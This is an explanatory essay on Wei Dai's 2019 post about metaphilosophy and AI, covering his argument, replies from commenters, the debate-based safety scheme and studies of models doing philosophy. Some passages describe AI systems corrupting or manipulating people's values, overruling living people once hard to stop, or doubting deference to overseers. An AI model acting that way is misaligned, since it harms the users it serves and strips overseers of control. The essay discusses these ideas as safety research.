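# Wei Dai's "Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy" (2019)

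## The post and why Dai thought AI needs good philosophy

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how people do it, and what counts as progress in it. Wei Dai posted *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, a short essay on the subject, on 10 February 2019 (UTC) to the discussion site LessWrong and to its sister site for AI safety research, the Alignment Forum. Dai is a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and cryptocurrency. He has also written for many years about AI safety, decision theory and metaphilosophy. In 2026, he and the research group behind Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* were still discussing whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the far future.

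Dai uses "solving metaphilosophy" to mean understanding philosophical reasoning at least as well as people now understand mathematical reasoning. Most of the essay is about what philosophy is and what to do until that question is answered. Dai says why this matters in the two opening sentences but argues for it elsewhere, mainly in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019), a companion post published in the same minute. That post reproduces a comment he had written during a discussion of why AI safety matters. He remarked that he had been making the argument since the early days of the field, apparently without much success.

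To illustrate the kind of mistake Dai had in mind, suppose engineers learn to copy a person's brain into software, and a well-meaning AI offers everyone a move into a comfortable simulated world. This may be a great gift if the copies are conscious. But if they aren't, the AI will have replaced conscious people with software that experiences nothing, even though it talks and behaves exactly as contented people do. The AI's designers might have built in this mistake years earlier without noticing, by assuming that the right computation is enough for consciousness. No known measurement would expose the error, and philosophers have no agreed method for finding it by argument.

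### The argument

Set out as premises and a conclusion, Dai's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. A good long-term future depends on right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard.
2. A powerful AI, or a civilization of humans and AIs, that acted on wrong answers would probably waste most of what the future could hold.
3. So a good future requires some route by which right answers come to guide what the AI does.

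Dai thinks each of these routes looks likely to go wrong somewhere, given human failings, competition and the difficulty of coordination. He calls solving metaphilosophy only "one way" to avoid the disaster.

The first premise involves nearly all of philosophy, judging by a list in Dai's earlier post *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013), which discusses an AI that takes charge of the universe's resources. Such an AI would need moral philosophy to know which arrangements of matter are worth bringing about, and moral philosophy depends on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics and aesthetics. It would also need decision theory, epistemology and the philosophy of mathematics, or it might keep making bad decisions forever. An AI with a narrower job would need less philosophy, so the premise is most secure for the very powerful systems that Dai was writing about.

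Dai also assumes, without saying so, that an AI clever enough to be dangerous will not become a good philosopher on its own. He had given a reason for this in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, which LessWrong's *Meta-Philosophy* index dates to 27 July 2010. An agent might assume from the start that some computer program generates everything it observes, spread its probabilities over all such programs, and revise them as evidence comes in. It could be superb at prediction, but it would assign probability zero to a world that no program can compute, and no amount of evidence raises a probability of zero. Dai thought that this agent, unlike a human, could not wonder whether its starting assumption was a mistake. One reader objected that the agent would still predict its observations as well as any human, since the human is part of the world that it models. This objection weakens the example as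 a case of practical failure, but not Dai's narrower point that an agent can be very intelligent without being able to question its own foundations. In 2013 he allowed that every superintelligence might develop an interest in philosophy, but he saw no way to be confident of it beforehand.

### Astronomical waste

Dai's phrase for the loss comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimated what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster has 10¹³ stars, that a civilization could draw 10⁴² operations per second of computing power from each, and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second. On those figures, each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or some 10²⁹ a second. Even if only biological humans are counted, at ten billion per star, the loss exceeds ten trillion lives a second.

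Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so delay matters far less than the chance of never reaching them. For a utilitarian, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Dai worried instead that a civilization might survive and reach the stars on schedule, but fill them with the wrong things. When a reader of the 2013 post complained that the phrase presupposed total utilitarianism, the view that more happy lives always make the world better, Dai replied that he had meant any large shortfall from the best attainable outcome. He argued that someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering would face the same philosophical questions. He also said he had written the post from only one part of his divided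 moral outlook, the part that sees no upper limit to value. So the argument does not depend on one ethical theory, though it loses much of its force for anyone who thinks that what happens beyond Earth hardly matters.

The phrase "beyond astronomical" in the essay's opening refers to a more speculative idea. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, posted in June 2018, Dai suggested that our universe might be a simulation inside much larger universes, and that our descendants might be able to influence what happens there. If so, most of the value at stake could lie outside the universe we see. Pursuing it would take a long chain of reasoning about whether such universes exist, how to affect them, and how to value the strange things in them, with no way to check any step by experiment. Dai wanted a civilization able to work out whether it should attempt this, and did not claim that anyone should do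 so now.

### Five routes and their weak points

At first, Dai saw only three ways for AI to turn out well in this respect. Other people later came up with two more, which made him slightly more optimistic.

The most direct approach is for people to answer every philosophical question that matters before they build the AI, and to write those answers into it. This would be hard, since philosophers have worked on some of these questions for centuries. In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, Dai pointed out that the builders would also have to anticipate every philosophical problem the AI might face until the end of the universe. They can foresee some, such as what a decision-maker should do when others can copy it, or what happens to an AI's goals when its understanding of what the world is made of changes radically, but they can't know which problems they have missed.

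Solving metaphilosophy would make the list unnecessary. If people understood philosophical reasoning well enough to write it down as an algorithm, the AI could deal with new problems as they arose. Dai had already written in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* that a safe and beneficial AI seemed to require solving either metaphilosophy or the philosophical problems themselves within decades. He was not optimistic about either, but he thought metaphilosophy looked slightly easier, or at least less explored. By 2013 he thought it might be the most promising approach, though he admitted the evidence was slight. So few people had tried it that nobody could show it was beyond human ability, but nobody had made visible progress either.

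Builders who cannot explain philosophy might still have an AI learn it from humans or consult simulated humans. Dai objects that people cannot easily test or debug what they do not understand. Some of these designs also require the AI to become enormously powerful before it can run the simulations that supply its philosophy, so nobody can safely try the design out first, and it is unclear what keeps the AI from doing harm until it can run them.

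The post also discusses the long reflection, a period in which humanity halts technological progress after developing AI but before colonizing space, and spends thousands or millions of years on philosophy. Dai believed he got the idea from an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill. He thought the work would fairly likely take at least a hundred years. He also thought that a pause of a century differs little strategically from one of a million years. That seems right, because even a century-long pause requires nearly everyone to hold back while any defector stands to gain a great deal.

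The remaining route relies on corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction and helps its overseers keep control of it. Some users will care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs would keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they had found the answers. The future would be mostly good only if there were enough such users and humanity's ignorance didn't lead to disaster in the meantime. Dai's main doubt was whether AIs could keep people "safe" in the sense this plan needs, and much of his writing from the period explains why. He later added, in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, that an AI that reasons better than humans about philosophy and strategy may have trouble justifying its own deference to them.

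A commenter called Shmi objected that lists of the only possible ways something can happen usually reflect a lack of imagination. Dai replied that he had listed the ways he and others had thought of, and that when people search for some time and find only difficult approaches, this is evidence that the problem is hard. Shmi granted that it was some evidence, which is the most a list like this can provide.

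### Value corruption

Dai's doubts about keeping people safe rest on a comparison with machine learning. A trained system can do well on familiar cases and fail badly on unfamiliar ones, and an adversary can often construct an input that fools it. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more reliable, since people also acquired them in a narrow range of circumstances. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), he described two ways AI could corrupt those values, changing them through manipulation or pressures that people would not endorse, rather than through good reasons.

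An AI can corrupt people's values unintentionally. While trying to help, it might give people so much power so fast that their moral development cannot keep up, or offer them pleasures more addictive than any video game. In trying to learn what its users most want, it would in effect be searching for the inputs that make their judgement least reliable. If a user asked for a moral argument, it might produce one that is extremely persuasive but wrong.

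In a world with many AIs serving different owners, each owner also has a reason to use AI to deliberately shift other people's values in a convenient direction. Dai thought the attacker has the easier job, because it can measure success simply by checking whether the target has adopted the new values. A defending AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and nobody has a clear criterion for that. Cutting off all outside contact would work as a defence, but it would severely limit the person's own moral growth. People with simple, settled values also have an advantage over people with complex values and many doubts, because they can tell their AIs to block any message that might change their minds.

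One reader asked how a person's values could be wrong, since those values are the standard of what is right for that person. Dai had no definitive answer, but appealed to the intuition that some values are more arbitrary than others. On this view, people have less reason to follow a value produced by a cosmic ray striking the brain than one with a deep philosophical justification, and a value extended at random to alien circumstances is more like the cosmic-ray value. The intuition is plausible, but turning it into a test would require the philosophical understanding that is missing. A convinced relativist could reject the idea that values can be corrupted, and with it much of Dai's case against relying on corrigible AI.

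### Replies from William_S and Rohin Shah

The commenter William_S suggested that the argument conflated two goals, since solving philosophy might be necessary to reach the best possible future but not a pretty good one in which our descendants live happy lives. Dai agreed that there was "a significant chance" that humanity would get lucky in this way, but thought it unwise to rely on luck when trying to minimize existential risk. He pointed to his posts on larger universes and on value corruption. William_S then accepted the weaker conclusion that more work on philosophy is worthwhile because a great deal of value is at risk, but not that even a pretty good future is doomed without it.

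William_S had the stronger argument about larger universes, because we could miss out on them and still have a future most people would be delighted with. Value corruption is different because it could lose us even that pretty good future, as Dai said in his last reply. He added that he saw few ways to prevent it other than much more philosophical progress. A mistake in the example of the unconscious copies would also lose us that future.

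The longer exchange was with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a newsletter on the field. Shah was most hopeful about corrigible AI, though very unsure. He expected overseers who care about philosophy to worry about their values drifting, since many people already do. He thought a corrigible AI that knew they were cautious would take care not to corrupt them. Deliberate manipulation seemed to him like an incentive problem that policy work should address.

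Dai asked whom the AI would be corrigible to. Competition pushes companies to satisfy their customers, so the customers would have to be careful too. If the AI answers to the companies or their overseers instead, those people gain tremendous power, which is itself corrupting. He added that wanting to avoid risk is different from knowing how to avoid it. An AI unsure of what its overseer wants has to ask, and the question itself may do harm. Shah hoped that most power would rest with the overseers and that broader governance would stop customers from harming everyone else, but he agreed that the overseers' power was a problem. He suggested that the AI could hold back dangerous questions until it had helped its overseers develop a theory of value corruption.

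That last suggestion assumes that AI can help with hard philosophy before humans understand how philosophy works, and Shah and Dai never agreed on this. They did agree that AI is not the underlying problem. Shah thought the problem was that human judgement fails in unfamiliar conditions, especially on moral questions. Dai said he would be quite concerned about that even in a world without AI, though moral progress would have a better chance of keeping pace with technology there.

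Dai conceded that his objections were not conclusive. Shah took his own optimism out of the newsletter because he had no good arguments for it, but he remained optimistic. He noted that over the past few centuries, philosophical progress seemed to have improved the world faster than technology had corrupted people's values, though he admitted that if our ancestors' values had been corrupted, we would not see it that way.

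## Dai's seven descriptions of what philosophy is

The central part of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* describes philosophy in seven ways, each leading to the next. Only the first, that philosophy is the attempt to answer confusing questions, works as a definition. The next three are empirical claims: philosophy lets people handle unfamiliar cases, it is slow but may work on any kind of problem, and people have mostly used it to find methods. The last three are analogies that compare philosophy to a high complexity class, an endless debate and a computer that can always revise its output.

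### Confusing questions

Dai describes philosophy as trying to answer confusing questions, or questions that people have no established method for answering. Whether 91 is prime isn't a philosophical question, since anyone can check it, but whether numbers exist is, because people don't agree on what would count as checking.

On this definition, a subject stops being philosophy once someone finds a reliable way to study it. Readers of Dai's 2010 post *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* had already noticed this pattern. Physics began as natural philosophy, and economics as an offshoot of moral philosophy. Psychology arguably broke away with Wilhelm Wundt's experiments in the late nineteenth century, and mathematical logic had done so by about 1930. Thane Ruthenis starts from much the same definition in the prize-winning essay *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, and suggests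 that a subject breaks away when someone finds assumptions that let researchers study one part of the world without the rest, so that a physicist needn't learn psychology. The new concepts must also work on cases beyond those that inspired them. Phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning materials released, failed this test because it had to have positive weight in some materials and negative weight in others.

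One commenter on the 2019 essay argued that philosophers are good at asking questions, and at splitting off pieces small enough for a science to handle, but hopeless at answering questions. Another saw philosophy as the "mother" discipline of the sciences and argued that it has answered a great deal, since physics is still largely the philosophy of the material world. The two agreed about most of the history and differed mainly over whether physics should still be called philosophy. Dai's definition implies that it should not. But the definition also makes philosophy's lack of answers a result of labelling, so that lack is not evidence that philosophers are bad at finding answers.

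A third commenter pointed out that philosophers propose answers all the time but fail to convince each other. For about 2,300 years they largely agreed that knowledge is justified true belief. Then Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone has good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck. Another commenter replied that philosophers generate plenty of hypotheses but have few ways to eliminate them, so the list of credible answers tends to grow. This explanation seems closer to the real difficulty than the charge that philosophers only ask questions.

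### Unfamiliar cases and the Bayesian coin

Dai next suggested that some questions are confusing because of distributional shift, in which a learner meets cases unlike those it was trained on. He thought machine learning systems extrapolate more or less at random in such cases, while people sometimes notice that a case is strange and feel confused instead of applying their old habits. They may feel this when they ask whether insects matter morally, or whether torturing one person is worse than a vast number of people each getting a speck of dust in the eye. Philosophical reasoning then gives them a chance to extend what they know in a principled way. Dai supported this mainly with moral examples, where nobody can check whether the extension was correct.

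A commenter suggested that a simpler mechanism could explain the feeling. An agent that follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, might feel confused whenever evidence spreads its probabilities over a wider range. The feeling would be useful because it would prompt the agent to explore before committing.

Suppose the agent starts by treating every rate of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the standard deviation of its estimate is 0.29. After 1,000 heads in a row, it expects heads about 99.9% of the time, and the standard deviation is about 0.0010. A single tail raises this to about 0.0014, so the agent becomes less sure, but only slightly compared with how unsure it was at the start.

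The account has a bigger problem when the agent's assumptions are wrong. Suppose a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, but the agent assumes that every toss is independent and has the same chance of heads. It will come to estimate that chance as one half. The standard deviation will fall from about 0.14 after ten tosses to 0.016 after a thousand, so the agent grows more confident while missing an obvious pattern.

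A wider set of starting assumptions that included alternating coins would fix this example. But the agent in Dai's 2010 argument already considers every computable pattern and still can't recognize an uncomputable world, even if it finds a box that correctly predicts whether any given program will ever stop, something no program can do. Critics objected that the agent could at least learn to trust the box. One reader had thought the agent would be unable to cope in such a world, but withdrew the claim after realizing that the agent's hypotheses are about its observations, not whole universes.

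Dai replied with a betting game in which the agent watches an endless string of ones, with zeros only at positions that grow faster than any program can compute. The agent wastes bets on zeros at positions that are easy to describe, such as twice the position of the last zero, and fails to bet on the real zeros when they come. A person who knows the rule avoids the wasted bets. When a critic objected that the person had inside knowledge, Dai agreed that it is a deep problem how anyone could come to believe such a rule. But the usual argument for this kind of agent is that in the long run it does as well as any computable rival, even one with inside knowledge, and that guarantee requires a computable world.

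The game shows a limit on what the agent can do, but in a very contrived setting. The alternating coin is a more ordinary example of the same limit. Bayes' rule describes how to respond to surprising evidence within a set of hypotheses, while Dai was interested in how people come to suspect that the set itself is wrong.

### Slow, general and best used on methods

If philosophy is how people deal with unfamiliar cases, it might work on every kind of problem. Dai says only that there seems to be no reason to think otherwise. His claim that philosophy is painfully slow is better supported. Humanity has worked on some philosophical problems for thousands of years without reaching final solutions, and a person who spends a lifetime on one has little chance of justified confidence in an answer. Dai thinks this slowness explains why unfamiliar situations are still dangerous for people, even though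 they have a general way of handling them.

Because philosophy is slow, the claim that it is general is also hard to test. A problem that stays open for two thousand years may need more time or may be beyond philosophers' methods, and the record looks the same either way. A reader of the 2010 post raised a related worry that if human thinking has a blind spot that hides itself, nobody will ever notice it. Having no reason to doubt that philosophy is general is therefore weak evidence that it is.

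Since philosophy is so slow, Dai thinks it makes sense to use it to find faster methods and then use those methods on individual problems. He says people have done this. They once used philosophy to study nature directly, as natural philosophy, but now use it to study how science works. Similarly, they now use it to work on logic and the philosophy of mathematics instead of individual mathematical problems, and on decision theory instead of individual decisions. Metaphilosophy would apply the same approach to philosophy itself.

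Decision theory fits this account well. *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* traces its growth from early studies of gambling, through expected value and subjective probability, to general rules for choosing under uncertainty. Science fits less well, because researchers did not wait for philosophers to give them a finished method. They were doing recognizable science by the late 1700s, long before Karl Popper set out his philosophy of science in the 1930s. A commenter added that Popper's rules now follow from approximate Bayesian reasoning and therefore belong to mathematics. Another thought that philosophy was harder to get rid of, because mathematicians must justify their axioms by intuition and scientists must interpret their data.

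### Debate and complexity classes

A method that can solve every problem in a large class must be powerful enough for the hardest of them. Dai concludes that philosophy probably has a "high computational complexity class". A complexity class groups problems by how much time, memory or other resources a computer needs as the problems get bigger. Dai also wants to include human measures, such as how much time a person or a civilization would need to reach an answer, and how many rounds of debate.

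The last measure comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. They proposed training AIs by having two of them argue in turns before a human judge, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. To see how much debate could extend what a weak judge can decide, they replaced the human with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters, Alice and Bob, have unlimited computing power. Alice tries to make H accept a claim q, and Bob tries to make H reject it.

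| Statements the judge sees | The answer is yes if | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts q | P |
| One, from Alice | some x makes H accept: ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Two, from Alice and then Bob | some x works against every reply y: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number, n | the same pattern holds with n turns | ΣₙP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | the pattern continues for that many turns | PSPACE |

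NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. Each further turn moves one level up the polynomial hierarchy. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle such a large question. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows the second figure is false and challenges it. Alice divides that range in turn, Bob again challenges the false part, and after four rounds she is left claiming that 15 is prime. The judge can refute this by dividing 15 by three. For the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, the same procedure takes about a hundred rounds, although no judge could check every number.

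Irving and colleagues called these results "analogies only". In practice, debate also requires that lying be harder than refuting a lie, which depends on the people and the subject. The original scheme also had a technical weakness, because the honest side might have to simulate exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives versions in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest opponent who can use exponentially many.

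Another weakness, the problem of obfuscated arguments, matters more for philosophy. A dishonest debater can build a long, complicated argument to which the honest debater has no short reply. Barnes and Christiano identified this problem in 2020, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes it. Bob always knows which half of Alice's count is false, but in a dispute over free will, even an honest and brilliant opponent may not know which step to attack.

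One commenter rejected Dai's conclusion on other grounds, arguing that philosophers need to work out how to solve problems, not solve every case themselves, and that finding a method may be much easier than using it. For example, a programmer can spend an afternoon writing an exhaustive search for the best move in Go, but the search would never finish in practice. This is a good objection to Dai's inference, especially since he has said that philosophy is best used for finding methods, but it doesn't show that finding them is easy. Ruthenis suspects the opposite, because finding the right concepts for a field seems to require a long search, usually by whole communities, while any competent researcher can apply them afterwards.

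### Debate without a last round

Dai's next description restates the complexity idea in terms of what philosophers visibly do. They propose ideas, arguments, counterarguments and replies, and try to judge these as they go. People complain that the debate never ends, but Dai thinks this is understandable if philosophy is a very general method for solving very hard problems.

Dai contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can end a debate, as a single checkable statement does in NP. Clarke-Doane explains in *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy* that, in practice, a proof is an argument that convinces experts that a formal proof exists. Experts can make mistakes, so Dai allows a couple more rounds for finding and fixing flaws. He suggests that perhaps no fixed number of rounds would settle every question in philosophy. This doesn't imply that some debates would never end, since the number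 of turns in a PSPACE debate also grows with the question, yet each debate ends.

A commenter explained the difference between philosophy and mathematics by calling philosophy "weakly verifiable argumentation". A mathematician can break a proof into small steps and check each one against agreed axioms. Philosophers have no such list of safe steps, so a new argument may undermine any existing one, and a later argument may then undermine the new one. They can still make progress if they are good at judging which arguments are strong, but they never know for certain that they've judged correctly. The commenter left open whether philosophy rests on undiscovered axioms, in which case all of it might eventually become mathematics.

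This account fits the history of the definition of knowledge, which seemed correct until someone thought of a counterexample. It also suggests that philosophers can reject a general theory much faster than they can confirm one, since a single convincing case may refute it.

Irving and colleagues had considered questions too hard for a debate to settle. In their scheme, one debater may argue that a question will take more than, say, a hundred steps to resolve, and wins if the other can't resolve it within that limit. Judges have to reward this sparingly, because debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know anything, a position philosophers have long taken seriously.

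### A machine that never announces that it has finished

Dai's last description comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and is usually said to solve a problem by printing an answer and stopping. Schmidhuber's general Turing machine can change what it has printed and doesn't have to stop. It solves a problem if its output settles on the right answer after finitely many changes.

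Alan Turing proved that no ordinary computer program can correctly report, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. A general Turing machine can eventually settle on the right answer because it can revise its output. It prints "never halts", simulates the program step by step, and changes its answer to "halts" if the program stops.

If the program stops at step 1,000,000, the printed answer is wrong until then and right afterward. If the program never stops, the answer is right from the start, but no observer ever learns that it is final. At step 999,999 the two cases look the same. There can be no general rule for how long to wait, because an ordinary machine could then solve Turing's problem by waiting that long and reading the answer. Dai thinks philosophers are in a similar position, because they keep changing their minds, or their degrees of confidence, as new arguments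 arrive, and never really know when they have reached a correct answer.

Dai's comparison of philosophy to a general Turing machine conflicts with two of his other descriptions. Schmidhuber proved that no general Turing machine can work out, even in the long run, which programs for such machines will settle on an answer and which will keep changing it forever. If philosophy works like one of these machines, it can't be fully general.

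The other conflict is with the idea that no fixed number of rounds of debate is enough. Chernov and Schmidhuber noted in 2006 that machines of this kind can compute exactly the functions on whole numbers that an ordinary machine could compute if it could look up the answer to any halting problem. Despite this power, two moves are enough if the judge can wait as long as needed. Alice names a moment and claims that the machine will always answer yes after it. Bob has to name a later moment at which it answers no, and the judge runs the machine to that moment to check. Real judges can't wait indefinitely, and no philosopher could name the moment when an argument will be over, so both descriptions may still fit philosophy as people practise it.

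### Whether philosophy settles on right answers

A general Turing machine may also keep changing its output forever, or settle on a wrong answer. Dai's comparison therefore assumes that philosophy eventually settles on the truth. Philosophy's constant changes of position are no evidence against this. A reader of the 2010 post mentioned the philosopher Kevin Kelly, who holds that any method of learning from experience must revise its conclusions several times before it reaches the truth, and that a good method keeps revisions few.

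The best evidence for convergence again comes from decision theory, where Dai thought people had discovered objective truths that don't depend on peculiarities of the human mind. But in the same post he wrote that objective truth in ethics either doesn't exist or is much harder to find. So the assumption of convergence is weakest in ethics, which is central to his argument about AI.

Dai has since written that the problems he sees in planning for a good future seem to require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy that shows the right way to reflect on topics such as values and convinces everyone. Such agreement would be encouraging, but people can also stop changing their minds because they no longer listen to objections. One commenter proposed studying the views that language models settle into, and remarked that some of these may be closer to dogma than to philosophy. Another reader doubted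 that there is a correct way to do philosophy, just as there may be no correct preferences. In that case, careful people with different starting points could settle on different answers, and further debate would not show who was right.

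## What to do before philosophy is understood

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggests that until people solve metaphilosophy, they can try to protect the way humans do philosophy, or try to imitate it. Dai compares human philosophy to a machine that is its owner's only way to solve several very important problems, and it gives no sign when an answer is final. The owner would try to work out how the machine functions and build many copies. If that proved too hard, the owner could put layers of protection around the machine, or train a machine learning system to imitate its visible behavior.

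### Protecting the people who do philosophy

Protection could mean halting technological progress, so that people can go on thinking without new technology constantly putting them in situations they don't understand. Either most of the world would have to agree to the halt, or one group would need a large enough lead to impose it. Like the long reflection, an agreement is vulnerable because defectors gain so much. An imposed halt requires everyone else to trust the group in the lead.

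AIs could also take their goals from simulated humans. Dai described a version of this in 2018. Engineers would copy human brains into software and run the copies in a familiar, supportive virtual environment, where they had other people for company and no one could manipulate them. The AI's ultimate goal would be whatever these people would endorse after reflection. Because the simulation would need an impractical amount of computing power, Dai suggested giving the AI a hint that it can serve this goal for now by learning from actual humans. If those humans' values later became corrupted, the AI might by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out its goals directly from the simulated people.

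This approach is attractive because a corrupted generation would not determine the future. But the AI would overrule living people based on its own conclusions about simulated people, and it would start doing so only after the AI had become very hard to stop.

One reader said he would often trust people who are in a situation more than people reasoning about it from a safe distance. Another replied that the simulated people could choose any experience they thought would improve their judgement, and the first reader accepted this. Two other problems are harder to solve. The simulated people might conclude that they are probably in a simulation and behave differently because of it, or they might put their own interests ahead of those of the people outside.

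A third reader doubted that reflection is the part worth protecting. Someone's theory of society may imply that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, while their gut tells them it's wrong. Dai answered that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience. He imagined a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient, and asked whether the player may shut it down, whether it helps to save the game first if the player never intends to resume it, and whether it matters if identical creatures are living in another copy. Never shutting anything down isn't safe either, because the computing power might do more good elsewhere. Dai later suggested that instinct and reflection should check each other. That seems right, and it means that a protected environment would have to keep both working.

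### Imitation and the Gettier cases

The alternative is to train a machine learning system on what philosophers say and write. Dai objects that philosophers' thinking depends on internal states nobody can observe, so the training data would leave out something important. Dai also objects that unless people already understand how philosophy works, they have no good way to check that the imitation will reach the same answers as the philosophers in the end.

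To make the difficulty more concrete, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. People propose ideas, arguments and counterarguments, and they evaluate existing ones. Past arguments also change some hidden state in them, which alters how they propose and evaluate things in future. Dai gives no example, but Gettier's attack on the definition of knowledge as justified true belief can illustrate the three parts.

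In a 1963 paper, Gettier imagined a man, Smith, who has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins too. Most philosophers judged that Smith's belief was true and justified but wasn't knowledge. They had no rule to support this verdict, since the accepted definition of knowledge as justified true belief implied the opposite.

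After this case, philosophers began to check whether each new definition of knowledge counted beliefs that were true only by luck. Michael Clark suggested in the same year that knowledge must not rest on anything false, such as Smith's belief that Jones would get the job. Alvin Goldman later described a driver who sees a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes. The driver doesn't rely on a false belief in the way Smith does, but many philosophers still deny that he knows it is a barn. By 2000 Timothy Williamson was arguing that knowledge cannot be broken down into belief plus other ingredients.

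Someone training a system on this history would have the published cases and many of the published verdicts. They would lack the cases that Gettier and his critics thought of and dropped, and most of the private reactions behind the verdicts. They would also have no direct record of how philosophers' sense of a promising idea changed, only the later papers that it influenced.

A hidden state may still be learnable. Systems that predict text have to infer many things that writers leave unstated, and a good one could probably infer from decades of epistemology that philosophers had become suspicious of luck. But philosophy has had few turning points like this, and each was different. Dai's first objection is therefore more convincing as a point about scarce data than about what can be observed.

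The objection about checking is harder to answer. A system trained only on philosophy written before 1963 would accept the usual definition of knowledge, and so would most of the philosophers available to test it. Comparing their answers would not show whether the system would change its mind when given the case of Smith and his coins, let alone whether it could have invented the case. Developers can run that test today because they know the case, but they can't test a system on a counterexample nobody has thought of yet.

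Developers would also have to choose whom to imitate. A commenter on one of Dai's later posts observed that analytic philosophers and phenomenologists, who study the structure of experience, can each think the other's work isn't philosophy. Dai hoped to understand what both traditions are doing and then decide what to do next. He guessed that if that doesn't happen in time, developers will choose the training data by their own taste.

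### Learning only to evaluate

Dai thought that evaluating arguments might be the easiest of the three parts to learn. One could then train an evaluator and use ordinary search methods to find the arguments it rates most highly. He gave this "some chance" of working out well, but he did not see how anyone could be confident that leaving out the other two parts would be safe, especially in the long run.

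He doesn't say exactly what would go wrong, but one danger is that a powerful search will find arguments that the evaluator overrates. Suppose that each argument's score is its true quality plus an error, and that both follow bell curves of the same width. If the search picks the highest-scoring of a million arguments, about half of that argument's scoring advantage over the average will come from error. The search is still useful, because the winner's true quality will on average be about 3.4 standard deviations above that of a typical argument. But if large errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, perhaps because certain rhetorical tricks fool the evaluator completely, the winner may be hardly better than average.

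Human philosophers partly avoid this problem because they propose a limited range of arguments, and their judgement developed on that range. They also learn from being fooled. An evaluator whose judgement stopped changing in 1962 might have recognized Gettier's case as a good objection, but it would have kept approving definitions that philosophers soon learned to distrust.

### Testing the 2019 forecast

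Dai predicted that proposing and updating would be "very hard or impossible" for machine learning to capture. In mathematics, at least, AI can now propose new ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark and has helped to solve problems that had been open for years. This doesn't refute Dai, who was writing about philosophy and blamed a lack of training data. A developer can let a model attempt millions of proofs and reward those that pass a checker, but no such checker exists for theories of knowledge. In 2018 Dai warned that several approaches to alignment would mainly speed up work on problems that can be settled in few rounds of argument, and progress since then has roughly followed that pattern.

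Models can imitate how philosophers write. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, describes work in which GPT-3 produced text comparable to that of philosophers such as Daniel Dennett. Experts could tell AI-written philosophy from human-written philosophy more often than chance, but less reliably than expected.

Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) made a more demanding comparison in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* Each year from 2023 to 2025, a group of philosophy students and scholars, initially 16, chose questions they thought would distinguish human answers from AI ones. Eleven philosophy professors each answered one question, and a language model answered all the questions. The group then scored the anonymous answers out of five.

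| Year | Model | Model's average | Professors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model also led on originality. The study was small, many of the raters were students, and the professors received only 40 yuan a year, so they may not have done their best work. Even so, these results make it hard to claim that AI philosophy is obviously bad.

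In interviews, the same raters denied that AI could do real philosophical thinking. One of them had objected that a model's argument about free will led to an absurd conclusion. The model repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory, and the rater complained that it didn't feel the "pressure" that leads human scholars to change direction. The raters may have been prejudiced, since they knew in the interviews that they were discussing AI. But the complaint is also about whether a model revises its views, which ratings of single answers can't measure. A better test would follow a model through months of argument to see whether it starts to ask better questions.

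There is more evidence about how well models evaluate arguments. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of arguments, mostly on philosophical subjects, and rated them by hand. They asked models to rate critiques of the same argument and measured how often each model put them in the wrong order, counting worse mistakes more heavily. GPT-5 did best, with an error of 0.080, against 0.173 for random guessing. Newer and larger models generally did better.

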